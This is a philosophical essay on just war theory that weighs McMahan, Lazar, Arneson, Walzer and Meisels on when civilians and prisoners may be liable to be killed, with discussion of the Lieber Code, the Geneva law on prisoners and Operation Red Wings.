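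Arneson imagines an Allied spy in Germany during the Second World War who must kill one of two people to complete his mission. One is a young soldier who grew up in a culture that taught him never to question authority, and he is not to blame for fighting. The other is a civilian, a fervent Nazi who worked hard to bring Hitler to power but now does nothing to help the war effort. Killing either would help the mission equally. Arneson thinks the spy must kill the civilian. McMahan's criterion could support the same answer, since the civilian helped to create the threat.

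Arneson and McMahan disagree about people who had no effect on the threat. In another of Arneson's cases, a murderer in an armoured vehicle is driving straight at you on a mountain road. You can escape only by swerving onto the shoulder and killing a bystander who admires the murderer. The admirer has done nothing to you, but he would help to kill you if he could. Arneson thinks this disposition is enough for him to lose his right to life in that situation. On McMahan's criterion he keeps it, because he is not responsible for the threat. Arneson's principle would be alarming in a war, when many civilians hate the enemy and wish they could fight. He limits it by requiring that the killing advance the just cause, which killing a merely hostile civilian seldom does.

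Arneson also takes a broad view of what counts as helping a war. He argues that a restaurant owner who serves a bandit dinner acts as wrongly as a gun dealer who sells him a weapon, if both know that their help will enable a robbery. Most people think that only the dealer takes part in the crime. Arneson replies that the dinner might do more than the gun to make the robbery likely, and that the restaurant owner might even intend this. He concludes that being a combatant is a matter of degree, and he counts even army medics as combatants because they send soldiers back to battle.

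In *The Morality and Law of War*, Lazar cites the philosopher Cécile Fabre in support of the claim that civilians who produce goods for an army, including goods not designed for military use, can contribute to threats against particular people. He also credits Fabre and Helen Frowe, another philosopher, with the argument that soldiers who never harm anyone still contribute to the threat, because their presence draws fire away from more effective comrades.

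On these arguments, even an indirect contribution can count toward liability. This makes it easier to explain why an army cook is liable but harder to explain why a civilian baker with an army contract is not. According to Lazar, Fabre and Frowe are among those who think the exposure of many civilians to attack is a reason not to write the principle into law, but not a reason to think it false. McMahan, unlike Arneson, requires responsibility for the threat itself, and he protects the baker mainly on the basis of what killing him would achieve.

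### Sanctions against Russia

Because liability comes in degrees, a civilian can be liable to some harm without being liable to be killed. McMahan uses Russia's invasion of Ukraine to show the difference. He thinks most Russians are at least slightly responsible for their leader being in power. Once their leader began an unjust war, they had a responsibility, perhaps a duty, to object in some way, even if the danger meant doing so secretly. Enough Russians acting together could have stopped the war, though none could have done so alone.

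The people imposing sanctions had to choose who would bear a loss. If sanctions worked, many Russians would suffer a little hardship and fewer Ukrainians would die. Ukrainians bore no responsibility for the invasion, so McMahan thinks it was fairer for Russians to bear the hardship. Most of the effects did not violate Russians' rights, since nobody in Moscow had a moral right to a McDonald's hamburger. He admits that sanctions also hurt Russians who had openly opposed the war, which added to the injustice they had suffered from their own government.

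This justification depends on sanctions having a reasonable chance of working. McMahan thinks it was reasonable early in the war to expect that they would, but he accepts that they turned out to be largely ineffective and may have strengthened support for the government. If so, it would be hard to justify continuing them on the same grounds, however responsible the civilians were.

McMahan does not think the same civilians were liable to be killed. In December 2023 a Ukrainian missile attack on the Russian city of Belgorod killed at least 22 people, a day after Russia had fired more than 150 missiles at Ukrainian cities. A Ukrainian official said the attack had targeted only military facilities but gave no evidence. McMahan says that if the attack was a reprisal against civilians, it was terrorism with no moral justification.

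An attempt to kill Aleksandr Dugin killed his daughter, Daria Dugina, instead. Both were civilians, but McMahan does not call the attack terrorism, because both were influential propagandists for the war in Ukraine and perhaps more responsible for it than most Russian soldiers. It is less clear that the attack met his other conditions. Killing a propagandist who has already done great harm may still save nobody if his followers carry on.

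### Lazar's responsibility dilemma

McMahan's theory must make most soldiers on the unjust side liable to attack, because otherwise the defenders could not fight without killing large numbers of people who had kept their right to life. It must also leave most civilians on that side immune. Lazar argues that it cannot do both, because many soldiers and many civilians are responsible to about the same small degree.

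Suppose the invading country has 100 soldiers and 1,000 civilians. This table compares two possible thresholds of responsibility for being liable to be killed. All its figures are invented.

| Threshold | Soldiers liable | Soldiers not liable | Civilians liable | Civilians not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 400 | 600 |
| High | 40 | 60 | 50 | 950 |

With the high threshold, 950 civilians are not liable, but neither are 60 of the soldiers. The defenders cannot tell which ones, so an attack on a barracks would on average kill three people who are not liable for every two who are. Lazar calls the result contingent pacifism: a just war is possible in theory, but nobody could fight one in practice. The low threshold solves this problem because only 5 soldiers are not liable, but it also makes 400 civilians liable, more than four times the number of liable soldiers. Lazar says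 this opens the way to total war.

The low threshold would still not permit random attacks on a town, since 600 of every 1,000 civilians are not liable. But under the high threshold, the same proportion of soldiers are not liable, so anyone who thinks that proportion is too high to bomb the town has the same reason not to bomb the barracks.

An attacker might also be able to avoid most of the 600. Lazar imagines a country that can defeat an aggressor in a conventional war, losing 20,000 lives on its own side. It could instead destroy the aggressor's economic, political and social institutions without losing anyone, but this would kill 72,000 adults who are presumed liable and 18,000 children who are not. If harm to liable people does not count, the country only has to compare 18,000 deaths with 20,000, and it should kill the 90,000 civilians.

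The dilemma depends on how much soldiers and civilians overlap. Lazar points out that an American Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the crew never attack anyone. He also cites S. L. A. Marshall, an American brigadier general who claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. Other researchers have criticised Marshall's methods, though Lazar says some have supported his basic finding.

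Many soldiers also have good excuses. They may be unable to find out whether their war is just, because governments keep intelligence secret and spread propaganda. During both Gulf wars, Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion. Lazar adds that people reasonably care more about their own families and country, so they should be allowed to join a war to protect them with less certainty that it is just. But some civilians willingly vote for the war, pay for it and make its supplies. Even a maths teacher contributes if a boy he teaches later needs those skills as a gunner.

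### McMahan's replies

McMahan thinks this exaggerates the overlap. A soldier who goes armed into a war zone is usually prepared to kill rather than let the enemy kill him or his comrades. If he never has to, that is mostly luck. McMahan compares ordinary civilians to the other drivers on the road, including reckless ones, and a soldier to a driver who is trying to find you and run you over. The support crew of an aircraft carrier also make immediate and necessary contributions, since the planes could not fly without them, and most soldiers in support roles have been trained to fight. Soldiers' excuses may reduce their liability but do not remove it, because on McMahan's account a person can be liable without being to blame.

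Under McMahan's condition of instrumental efficacy, a person is liable to be killed only if killing her would reduce the threat to innocent people. Killing an armed soldier usually does this. Killing a voter usually does not, even if she strongly supports the war, so she is usually not liable. To continue with invented figures, suppose that killing would appreciably reduce the threat for 80 of the 95 soldiers above the low threshold, but only 10 of the 400 civilians. Most of those soldiers would remain liable and nearly all the civilians would not, even if the two groups were equally responsible.

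Lazar answers that attacks on civilians sometimes work. He cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who studied 13 suicide bombing campaigns that ended between 1980 and 2003. Most of the attacks were on civilians, and Pape found that seven of the campaigns led to significant policy changes towards the attackers' main political goals. McMahan replies that such attacks work by frightening the survivors, so they are opportunistic. A barely responsible voter might be liable to be killed if that were the only way to stop her small but necessary contribution to someone's death, but it does not follow that anyone may kill her to frighten her government.

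This is a substantial difference between bombing an army and bombing a city, and it would rule out most terrorism. It does not apply if the attackers kill enough civilians to deprive the army of money and supplies, because each death would then remove a small contribution, as a soldier's death does.

McMahan responds that the number of people killed matters when each is barely responsible. If 1,000 fully culpable attackers come to your door one after another, you may kill them all. If they are barely responsible, killing one might be permissible but killing all 1,000 might not. His tentative explanation is that sharing the harm would have been fairer in each case, had it been possible. Each killing therefore involves some unfairness, and eventually the total outweighs your claim to be spared.

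Lazar had already objected to counting numbers in this way. Suppose guards are holding a man unjustly and will execute him tomorrow. If adding guards could make each one immune, their leader could protect them all by recruiting enough of them. Under McMahan's later explanation, willing murderers would not gain immunity this way, because the explanation applies only to people who are barely responsible. But a gang of misled recruits still would, and an army of misled conscripts could too. McMahan can avoid that result only by insisting that conscripts contribute much more to the threat than civilians do.

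### Soldiers who are not liable

Even with the low threshold, 5 of the 100 soldiers have kept their right to life. McMahan also uses 95 per cent as an illustration and suggests that this proportion may be high enough to permit shooting an unknown enemy soldier. He supports this with a case in which a helicopter crew faces 99 enemy soldiers and one civilian whom the soldiers have forced into a uniform. The crew cannot tell which one is the civilian and shoot all 100 one by one. McMahan thinks the civilian's death can count as a side effect even though the shooter aimed at him, because the shooter reasonably mistook him for a soldier.

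Lazar rejects this way of describing intention. Someone who aims at a man's head and fires intends to kill him, whatever the shooter later learns about him. That seems right, and calling the death a side effect makes it look easier to justify than it is.

McMahan has a better argument for the liability of harmless soldiers who chose to be there. He compares such a soldier to a practical joker who pretends to be about to murder someone. If the victim draws a gun, it is fairer for the joker to die than the victim, because the joker is more responsible for the mistake. But this argument does not cover the civilian in the helicopter case, and it is weak for a conscript whose government would have shot him for refusing to wear a uniform. McMahan also accepts the argument that harmless soldiers contribute to the threat by drawing fire. Lazar calls this circular, because these soldiers contribute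 only if the enemy is already shooting at them, and any civilian near a target could contribute in the same way.

Strawser defends McMahan by comparing what people need to know in war and in ordinary self-defence. If a stranger runs at you with a knife, you need only reasonable evidence that he is responsible and has no justification before you may stop him. A Pole facing the German invasion has similar evidence, although soldiers in many other wars are less certain. With civilians, an attacker would also need to know that their contribution was more than negligible and that capturing them would not stop it. Strawser thinks attackers can seldom know this, except perhaps about high-level decision-makers.

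Strawser would replace the two legal categories with several grades of combatant and noncombatant, each with its own rules on when and how to use force. The grades would reflect how liable a conscientious army could reasonably judge people to be. This fits McMahan's theory well, but Strawser admits that it would demand almost Herculean self-control from soldiers. The scheme would also allow attacks on some people now classed as civilians.

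### Where the gap remains

McMahan's replies largely succeed in distinguishing a rifleman's liability from a taxpayer's. The rifleman poses a serious risk to particular people, and killing him removes that risk. The taxpayer makes a tiny contribution, and killing her achieves nothing unless it terrifies others or is part of a massacre. Lazar is right that both may be blameless, but these differences still affect their liability.

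The replies give much less reason to distinguish an army mechanic from a civilian contractor who repairs the same aircraft. Both may know what the aircraft will be used for, and both may be equally hard to replace. McMahan can say that the army mechanic has trained to fight and would do so if necessary, but even that difference disappears if the mechanic is medically unfit for combat. Contribution, necessity and effectiveness therefore protect most civilians, but they do not draw the same line as the law on who may be attacked.

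They also do not rule out every attack on people who played a tiny part in the war. McMahan imagines that Ukraine could end the war by using drones to kill 500 civilians in Moscow, all adults who had voted for Putin and consistently supported the invasion. Russia would withdraw from all of Ukraine except Crimea, which would save far more than 500 Ukrainians. The example of the careful driver suggests that the 500 could be liable despite their slight responsibility. But the drone attacks would use their deaths to influence other people, which stopping the driver's car does not do.

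McMahan leaves three answers open: the civilians are liable, they are not liable but killing them is justified as the lesser evil, or killing them is unjustified terrorism. The example is unrealistic, and he thinks that in practice Ukraine should not attack civilian targets except perhaps in the most dire conditions. But someone who believes in civilian immunity as a moral principle would choose the third answer regardless of how many lives the attack would save. Lazar thinks deliberate attacks on such civilians should be considered morally outrageous in almost any context, and that a theory of individual rights like McMahan's cannot explain why.

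## Killing prisoners who endanger their captors

Law and morality may also differ over prisoners when their captors are so exposed that keeping the prisoners alive endangers them. McMahan imagines a small unit of just combatants, soldiers whose side has a just cause. Deep in enemy territory, the unit captures some unjust combatants, whose side has none. If the unit lets them go, they will return to their base, raise the alarm and help hunt the unit down. If it takes them along as it tries to escape, they will slow it down, eat its rations and try to attract attention.

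McMahan thinks it could be permissible to kill them. By fighting in an unjust war, the prisoners have wrongfully made their own survival a grave threat to their captors, who have done no wrong by resisting. As with the minister, it is fairer for the people responsible for the loss to bear it, so he concludes that in these circumstances the prisoners have no moral right not to be killed.

He adds that the killing might count as self-preservation rather than self-defence if the direct threat came from other soldiers. A prisoner who would run back and guide a patrol to the unit is himself a threat, but one who walks so slowly that the patrol catches up is not. To justify killing the slow walker, McMahan has to rely on the prisoner's responsibility for the situation, as in the story of the villain on the respirator, who can no longer hurt anyone but whose death would let his victim escape. Anyone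 who would spare the villain has reason to spare the slow walker too.

Now suppose that a patrol of invaders behind the defenders' lines captures two of the defenders' soldiers. The patrol has the same practical problem, but McMahan holds that it may not kill its prisoners, even if their survival puts it in serious danger, because they have done nothing to lose their right to life. So just combatants have a moral right to be spared, while unjust combatants who endanger their captors are protected only by agreement or convention. McMahan expects Walzer to reject this difference as incompatible with the moral equality of combatants.

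### When killing a prisoner could be defensive

Few prisoners are in the position McMahan describes. One who is safely held in a camp threatens nobody, so liability does not permit killing him. Even a unit on the run usually has other options. It could tie the prisoners up and leave them with water where their own side will find them in a day or two, or gag them and take them part of the way. If the enemy treats captives decently, the unit's members could save their lives by surrendering, although that would weaken a justified defence. Some of these options leave the captors in more danger than killing the prisoners would. But McMahan thinks you must give up a finger if doing so lets a barely responsible attacker keep the use of his arms. By the same reasoning, the captors should accept some extra risk to spare conscripts who had little choice about fighting.

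Whether the extra risk to captors could justify killing their prisoners depends partly on the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a unit of six holds three prisoners, and that releasing them would raise each captor's chance of being killed from 20 to 30 per cent. Release would then lead to an expected 0.6 extra deaths among the captors (6 × 0.10), while killing the prisoners would cause three deaths for certain. If release raised the risk to 90 per cent instead, the expected number of extra deaths would be 4.2 (6 × 0.70). Prisoners could be liable to be killed even if more of them would die than the captors saved, because people responsible for a threat can be made to bear more of the harm. But in the first case it is hard to see how three barely responsible conscripts could be liable to be killed for so small a gain in safety. The captors would also have to estimate these chances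 while frightened, tired and in a hurry, with their own lives at stake.

If the captors promised to spare anyone who dropped his rifle, the prisoners gave up their means of defense because they trusted that promise. Each of them therefore has a further moral claim against the captors, whatever his government has agreed to. The promise does not always outweigh a threat to life, but it makes killing the prisoners harder to justify than shooting the same men before they surrendered.

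### The Lieber Code and Walzer's reply

The law once made an exception for commanders who would be endangered by taking prisoners. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union Army adopted *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States in the Field*, a code drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. To give quarter is to spare enemies who surrender. Article 60 forbids troops to refuse quarter out of hatred or revenge, but it lets a commander in great straits order no quarter "when his own salvation makes it impossible to cumber himself with prisoners". Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) points out that the humane treatment the code promised to prisoners depended on whether Union troops were willing to take any.

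This exception differs from McMahan's in two ways. First, any commander may use it, whatever his cause. Article 67 requires the same treatment of prisoners even if their captor considers their government a "wanton and unjust assailant". Second, it covers a refusal to take prisoners but does not address killing people whose surrender the troops have already accepted. Under Article 61, troops who give no quarter may not kill enemies already disabled on the ground or prisoners whom other troops have captured. McMahan's unit already holds its prisoners, so Article 60 might not have permitted it to kill them.

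Even then, there was little difference between refusing a surrender and killing a prisoner, since Article 49 counts enemies who have thrown away their arms and asked for quarter as prisoners of war. In modern law, the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat protects a soldier from when he surrenders until he comes into the enemy's power, according to a commentary on the Rome Statute (the International Criminal Court's treaty) extracted by the Case Matrix Network.

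Walzer rejects Lieber's exception. In a passage McMahan quotes, Walzer says that the commander can and should disarm the prisoners and release them, even if taking them along is impossible. Releasing them may be dangerous, but he says the dangers are "exactly the sorts of risks soldiers must accept".

The first part of this reply exposes a mistake in Lieber's reasoning, because a commander who cannot keep prisoners does not have to kill them. But it does not answer McMahan, whose case assumes that the released prisoners will help to hunt the unit down. Against McMahan, Walzer has to rely on the claim about risk. Soldiers should take risks to avoid killing harmless people, but these prisoners will soon be dangerous again. Under Walzer's own criterion, an army may attack sleeping soldiers because they belong to a force that will fight later. A prisoner who is certain to rejoin such a force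 tomorrow seems at least as dangerous, so Walzer needs a further reason why surrender protects the prisoner.

McMahan notes that Walzer never says whether the prisoners have a moral right not to be killed. Walzer distinguishes such rights from "war rights", which depend on agreement or custom. Walzer's example is an old naval code that protected merchant seamen on ships carrying military supplies. They lost their right not to be attacked once navies could no longer stop the ships and seize the cargo without an attack. If the prisoners in McMahan's case have only a war right to be spared, he and Walzer may not disagree about them, since McMahan also wants armies to respect the convention.

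The Lieber Code also offered a safer way to release prisoners, called parole. A captor could free a prisoner who pledged not to fight again in the same war unless he was exchanged for another prisoner. Anyone who broke his parole faced death if recaptured. Parole would have been little use to a hidden patrol, because the code forbade it on the battlefield and let ordinary soldiers give it only through an officer. A freed prisoner could also reveal the patrol's position without fighting again.

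### The modern rule

The US Army later ruled out killing prisoners in these circumstances. Its 1956 manual on land warfare, *FM 27-10*, says a commander may not kill prisoners because they slow him down, need a large guard, consume supplies or seem certain to be freed by their own side. He also may not kill them for self-preservation, even in airborne or commando operations, but he may restrain and strictly supervise them.

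The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to evacuate prisoners as soon as possible to camps away from the fighting, without exposing them to unnecessary danger. A unit hiding behind enemy lines cannot do this. Under Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I, if unusual conditions of combat prevent evacuation, the captors must release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions to ensure their safety. In the desert, that could mean leaving them some of the unit's water. Article 40 (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) also prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, with no exception for a commander in desperate circumstances.

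The Protocol therefore adopts Walzer's answer, but the United States does not fully accept it. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* quotes the Pentagon's manual, which says that release in these circumstances is "permissible, but is not required". When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Protocol, they wanted to make clear that captors need not release prisoners just because they cannot evacuate them immediately. The US position matters to a unit that could keep its prisoners tied up until it was ready to move, but it does not make killing them lawful.

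If McMahan is right about the morality, the law requires some soldiers to accept a serious danger of death for the sake of prisoners who share responsibility for that danger. Whether the soldiers should obey the law does not depend only on whether the prisoners have a right to life.

### The goatherds of 2005

Four US Navy SEALs faced a similar choice in Afghanistan in June 2005, during Operation Red Wings. Local goatherds came across the team hiding on a mountainside in Kunar province, and the SEALs let them go. Later that day, fighters attacked the team and killed three of the four. They also shot down a helicopter carrying a rescue force, killing all sixteen people on board.

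Much of the popular story comes from the survivor, Marcus Luttrell, and his 2007 memoir *Lone Survivor*. He wrote that the team had no rope to tie up the goatherds, that it discussed killing them and took a vote, and that he came to regret voting to let them go. The father of Michael Murphy, the officer in command, disputed that his son would have put such a decision to a vote. The goatherds also may not have given the team away. Mohammad Gulab, the Afghan villager who sheltered Luttrell, later said that the fighters had heard the team's helicopter arrive and had tracked the men down before the team released the goatherds. Estimates of the number of attackers range from about ten to more than a hundred.

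If Gulab is right, killing the goatherds would have saved nobody. The SEALs could not have known this, or that releasing the goatherds would lead to nineteen deaths. What they were permitted to do depends on the evidence they had at the time.

Even if Luttrell's account is entirely accurate, these captives differ from the prisoners in McMahan's case because nothing establishes that they had fought or helped anyone who did. Goatherds who stumble on a hidden patrol are not responsible for the danger this creates, so on McMahan's account they keep their right to life. Luttrell thought they were hostile, but McMahan does not treat hostility alone as a ground for liability. Arneson might, if the captives would gladly have helped to kill the team. Otherwise, a defender of killing them would have to argue that it would have been the lesser evil. That argument looks very weak when the choice is between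 certain death for several innocent people and an uncertain danger to four soldiers.

The case would be closer to McMahan's if one of the goatherds had been working as a lookout for the insurgents. He might then have been responsible for an unjust threat to the team, though whether the threat was unjust depends partly on whether the Americans had a just cause. The SEALs would still have needed to know which one he was, and his guilt would have given them no reason to kill the others.

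Walzer's reply is much more persuasive here than for captured soldiers. People who go armed into someone else's village have good reason to bear the risk of discovery themselves rather than shift it onto the villagers. The law also forbids killing civilian captives, even if one of them might inform the enemy.

### Reprisals and the safety of surrender

A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law. The Lieber Code made all prisoners of war liable to retaliation. If an enemy enslaved captured Union soldiers, the United States would retaliate with death, since it could not enslave anyone in return. A prisoner could therefore suffer for a crime in which he had no part. The code required careful inquiry before any retaliation and forbade retaliation as mere revenge. It also warned that unjust retaliation would drive both sides further from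 the rules. The Third Geneva Convention now bans all reprisals against prisoners.

McMahan suggests that if unjust combatants have only a conventional right to be spared, their own side could end that right by repudiating the convention. If their side violated the convention, they could in principle become liable to be killed in reprisal. Just combatants would keep their moral right to be spared whatever their own side did.

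The first claim follows fairly easily when the prisoners endanger their captors, because the convention was all that protected them. The second is harder to fit with the rest of McMahan's theory if it extends to prisoners in a camp. Suppose the invading army has started shooting captives, and the defenders shoot ten of their prisoners to make it stop. The ten threaten nobody, and they may have been in the camp since before the shootings began. Their deaths would help only by frightening their government, so killing them would be opportunistic, like killing the minister to scare his colleagues. An officer who had set up the policy of killing captives might be blameworthy enough to be liable to be killed for this purpose, but most prisoners would not be.

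Both sides also have practical reasons to keep surrender safe. Soldiers who expect to be killed if they give up have a strong reason to keep fighting, so more soldiers die on both sides. An army that kills captives also invites the same treatment of its own captured soldiers. A unit that kills its prisoners to escape gets most of the benefit, while much of the harm falls on comrades elsewhere who had no say in the decision.

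McMahan accepts these reasons. He sees no serious dispute that everyone does better in the long run if all parties respect prisoners' rights, and he compares the rule to the ban on poison gas. Soldiers who are wrong about their cause usually believe they are right, so they would claim any exception meant for just combatants. He therefore thinks killing prisoners is always morally perilous, and that soldiers should obey the prohibition in all but the most extreme circumstances. He also concedes that it might do more harm than good if people came to see the rules on prisoners as partly conventional.

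Fear of retaliation protects prisoners less when their captors expect few of their own soldiers to be captured, or when the enemy already kills everyone it captures. But even then, captors have a reason to spare their prisoners, because enemy soldiers are more likely to surrender if they expect to live.

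## The duty to protect the defenceless

McMahan wants armies to spare prisoners mainly because everyone does better in the long run when surrender is safe. Meisels instead thinks captors must not kill a disarmed man because he cannot defend himself. She thinks the same reason protects civilians, whatever they have done. If she is right, the strike on the minister is morally wrong as well as illegal, and so is killing the prisoners whose survival endangers the hidden unit.

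### Meisels's argument

McMahan calls the principles that hold in war independently of law and agreement the deep morality of war. Meisels (2012), in *In Defense of the Defenseless*, denies that these principles ever justify attacking the civilians and prisoners whom the law protects. She revised the essay as a chapter of her book *Contemporary Just War* (2017). Her argument has five steps:

1. The rules of war, moral as well as legal, rest on an age-old commitment to protect defenceless and vulnerable people.
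2. Civilians and prisoners are defenceless.
3. They have this protection because they are defenceless, so they keep it even if they are guilty.
4. A morality of war must be one that people at war can apply, so it can go only so deep into questions of individual guilt.
5. Morality therefore forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and prisoners, as the law does, and the two diverge little.

The commitment in step 1 is old. Medieval church law told armies to spare women, children, the old, the sick, pilgrims, peasants and the clergy. Fellmeth, in *Questioning Civilian Immunity*, quotes a declaration that every soldier, friend or foe, "is charged with the protection of the weak and unarmed". But medieval lawyers protected these groups because their members did not normally take part in war, and anyone who did take part lost his immunity. The list also included people who were not weak, such as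 strong young monks. So the history supports a duty to people outside the fighting at least as well as it supports a duty to the weak.

Step 3 separates Meisels from Walzer and McMahan. Walzer protects civilians because they are harmless, and a critic can reply that the minister has done great harm. McMahan bases liability on the minister's responsibility for that harm. Meisels can concede both points, because the minister still cannot stop a missile.

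Meisels adds that the same commitment links the reasons for going to war with the limits on fighting it. The idea seems to be that a state may resist an invasion because its people would otherwise be at the invader's mercy, so it would undermine its own case by killing people at its mercy. This is an attractive answer to McMahan's complaint that the law separates the two so sharply.

### Shue on torture

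The philosopher Henry Shue had used the idea much earlier, in *Torture* (1978), to argue that torture is in an important respect morally worse than killing in combat. A soldier in combat can usually fight back, but a torturer's victim is already in the torturer's power. Torture is an assault on someone defenceless, which can make it worse than killing, even though being killed seems more harmful. This would help explain why torture should be forbidden when killing enemy soldiers in a justified war is permissible.

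According to *Shue on Torture*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, killing a person in a just war is justified only if that person is not defenceless. The notes also give a sufficient condition that most people accept, that the person poses a threat. These conditions conflict when the enemy surprises a soldier in his sleep. The second permits killing him because he belongs to a threatening army, but the first forbids it because he cannot fight back. The notes defend surprise and deception as legitimate ways to deal with threats. If that is right, a threat can justify killing someone who is helpless at the time, and Shue's condition needs a narrower meaning of "defenceless".

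The notes place torture victims in between. They are not threats themselves but may be taking part in something threatening, like a captured courier whose silence keeps a supply route open. The minister is similar, since he carries no weapon but helps keep the war going.

Even so, someone could accept everything Shue says about torture and still permit the strike on the minister. A torturer controls his victim completely and tries to make him betray his own side. The defenders have no such control over the minister, who can resign, call for peace or continue the war. Meisels therefore has to extend the argument from torture to killing, and from captives to people who are free.

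### What "defenceless" means

The word has at least four possible meanings:

- A person is **unarmed** if he has no weapon within reach.
- He is **unable to resist** if he can neither stop the attack nor hit back.
- He is **unable to escape** if he cannot get out of the way in time.
- He is **out of the fight as a class** if he belongs to a group, such as civilians, prisoners or the wounded, whose members are not fighting.

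Five people serve as examples. The first is a soldier asleep beside his rifle, and the second is a soldier in open country under a drone he cannot hit. The third is a farmer who keeps a shotgun for foxes and takes no part in the war. The fourth is the minister, now at his desk with a drone overhead. The last is a bound man who has planted a bomb only he can stop.

| Person | Unarmed | Unable to resist | Unable to escape | Out of the fight as a class | Lawful to attack |
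|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping soldier | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soldier under a drone | No | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Farmer with a shotgun | No | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Yes | No |
| Minister at his desk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bound man | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last meaning matches the law in every case. An army clerk is a lawful target even when unarmed, while the farmer keeps his protection even if he has a weapon. The soldier under the drone is as helpless as the minister. If people were protected because they could not resist, an army would have fewer lawful targets as its weapons improved, and one with complete control of the air could lawfully attack almost no one.

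Some critics of drones might accept part of that result. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, asks whether killing by remote control is immoral in itself, apart from its legal and political drawbacks. Meisels, by contrast, defends such killings. Pavlović, Burelli and colleagues, in *Comments on Tamar Meisels' "Targeted Killing with Drones?"*, quote her description of them as the "best shot at combating terrorism" with the fewest deaths, so she cannot think that being unable to hit back is enough to make a person immune.

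She could reply that a soldier has some defence even while he sleeps, because his army posts sentries, operates air defences and will strike back. But the same army defends the minister, who probably has bodyguards as well.

*Contemporary Just War* gives a better answer. In it, Meisels follows the traditional view that soldiers lose their immunity because of the armed threat they pose. On her full position, then, the armed threat exposes soldiers to attack, and the duty to the defenceless protects everyone else. This fits the table but creates a difficulty for step 2. If "defenceless" just means "not part of the armed threat", civilians are defenceless by definition, and the word adds little to Walzer's claim that they are harmless. If it keeps its ordinary meaning, it gives a separate reason to spare the minister, but also a reason to spare the sleeping soldier. Meisels could say that the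 armed threat outweighs the soldier's helplessness, but she would then have to explain why the minister's contribution to the same threat, which may be much larger, cannot outweigh his own helplessness.

The bound man is the hardest case for her view, because he is defenceless in all four senses while his attack is still under way. Nobody has a defensive reason to kill him, since he alone can stop the bomb, but his captors may want to torture him. The UN Convention Against Torture prohibits this, even in war or any other emergency. On McMahan's criterion he is responsible for an unjust threat, so he could be liable to some harm if it would make him stop the bomb. A defender of torture may add that he is not completely helpless, because he can end the pain by cooperating. But that is true only if his captors have the right man, since an innocent prisoner has no information to give them and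 so cannot make them stop.

### Guilty people who cannot fight back

Outside war, helplessness does not always protect a guilty attacker. The villain on the respirator is helpless, yet McMahan thinks his victim may take the battery that keeps him alive. A more ordinary case supports the same conclusion. A man sets fire to a house with a family inside, then collapses drunk against the only door. The family can get out only by forcing the door open so hard that it crushes him. Few people would say the family must stay in the fire because the man cannot defend himself.

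A duty to protect the defenceless can also count in favour of an attack. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, points out that many of the people who ran Nazi concentration camps did not belong to the armed forces or take part in hostilities. Suppose one of them is at his desk arranging a transport of prisoners, and a sniper could prevent it by killing him. He is defenceless against the sniper, but the prisoners are far more helpless. Tadros thinks that, if anything, it is better to kill someone taking part in genocide than an ordinary enemy soldier.

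Meisels could answer that the duty limits what soldiers may do rather than giving them a goal. On this reading, a soldier must not attack defenceless people, even to save more of them. But step 1 refers to a commitment to protect, and protecting people normally involves more than not shooting them. She would still need to explain why the official's helplessness counts against the sniper while the prisoners' helplessness does not count in his favour.

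The most promising reply is that war requires protecting people by class. In *Contemporary Just War*, Meisels rejects the comparison between war and domestic crime. She follows John Locke in holding that the crucial feature of war is that the two sides have no common judge. She first uses this idea to defend soldiers. Because nobody can prove that an individual soldier is guilty of injustice, others must presume him innocent, morally as well as legally. McMahan objects that treating people according to their class ignores what each of them has done. Meisels answers that respect for individual rights requires equal treatment, because equal treatment stops soldiers from being penalised for their nations' causes.

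The same reasoning could cover civilians. A drone crew is not a court. It sees only its own side's evidence, and the minister has no chance to answer it. Civilian immunity would then work like a presumption of innocence that nobody in the war has the authority to set aside.

If the presumption matters because clear rules save more lives, the argument is about useful rules and no longer about the defenceless. McMahan can accept all of it, since he already thinks the law should protect every civilian. He would say only that the minister has no moral right to this protection apart from the law.

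But a presumption of innocence can also be a right of the accused. A court that convicts a man without a hearing wrongs him even if he committed the crime. Similarly, the defenders might wrong the minister by killing him on their own judgement, even if that judgement is correct. Meisels can then say that the minister himself has a complaint, which an argument based on useful rules does not show.

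But emergencies often override such a complaint. The family in the burning house do not owe the arsonist a hearing, because they would die while they waited. The people under the minister's shells can make the same argument. Meisels also allows that soldiers may not be equal "at some theoretically deep moral level", but holds that they are equal from any practical moral perspective. If she thinks the same of civilians, her position is much closer to McMahan's. They would agree that the minister differs morally from an infant, but disagree about whether anyone at war may act on that difference.

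Step 4 is her reason for saying that nobody may. A principle that soldiers could never apply would not guide them, whatever its theoretical merits. McMahan can reply that people can be liable even when it is hard to discover who they are, just as an unsuspected murderer is still a murderer. The minister's case also assumes that the defenders know the facts, so they could apply the principle in at least that case. Step 4 is a much stronger objection to a general policy of hunting guilty civilians than to this one strike.

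Meisels's argument is stronger for prisoners. Captors have disarmed a prisoner, and they control his food, movements and contact with his own side. People who make someone helpless usually acquire a special responsibility for him, even if he is guilty. The defenders have no such relationship with a minister at his desk in an enemy capital. So the duty to the defenceless may forbid shooting a bound prisoner even if it does not forbid a strike on the minister.

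### Lazar's more modest claim

Lazar (2015), in *Sparing Civilians*, argues that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, but not that it is always wrong. Tadros explains that the comparison holds constant the number of people affected, the degree of harm and the aim of the killing. The thesis allows for rare exceptions. Lazar thinks fundamental rights are much more than tie-breakers but less than absolute, so a large enough good could justify infringing them.

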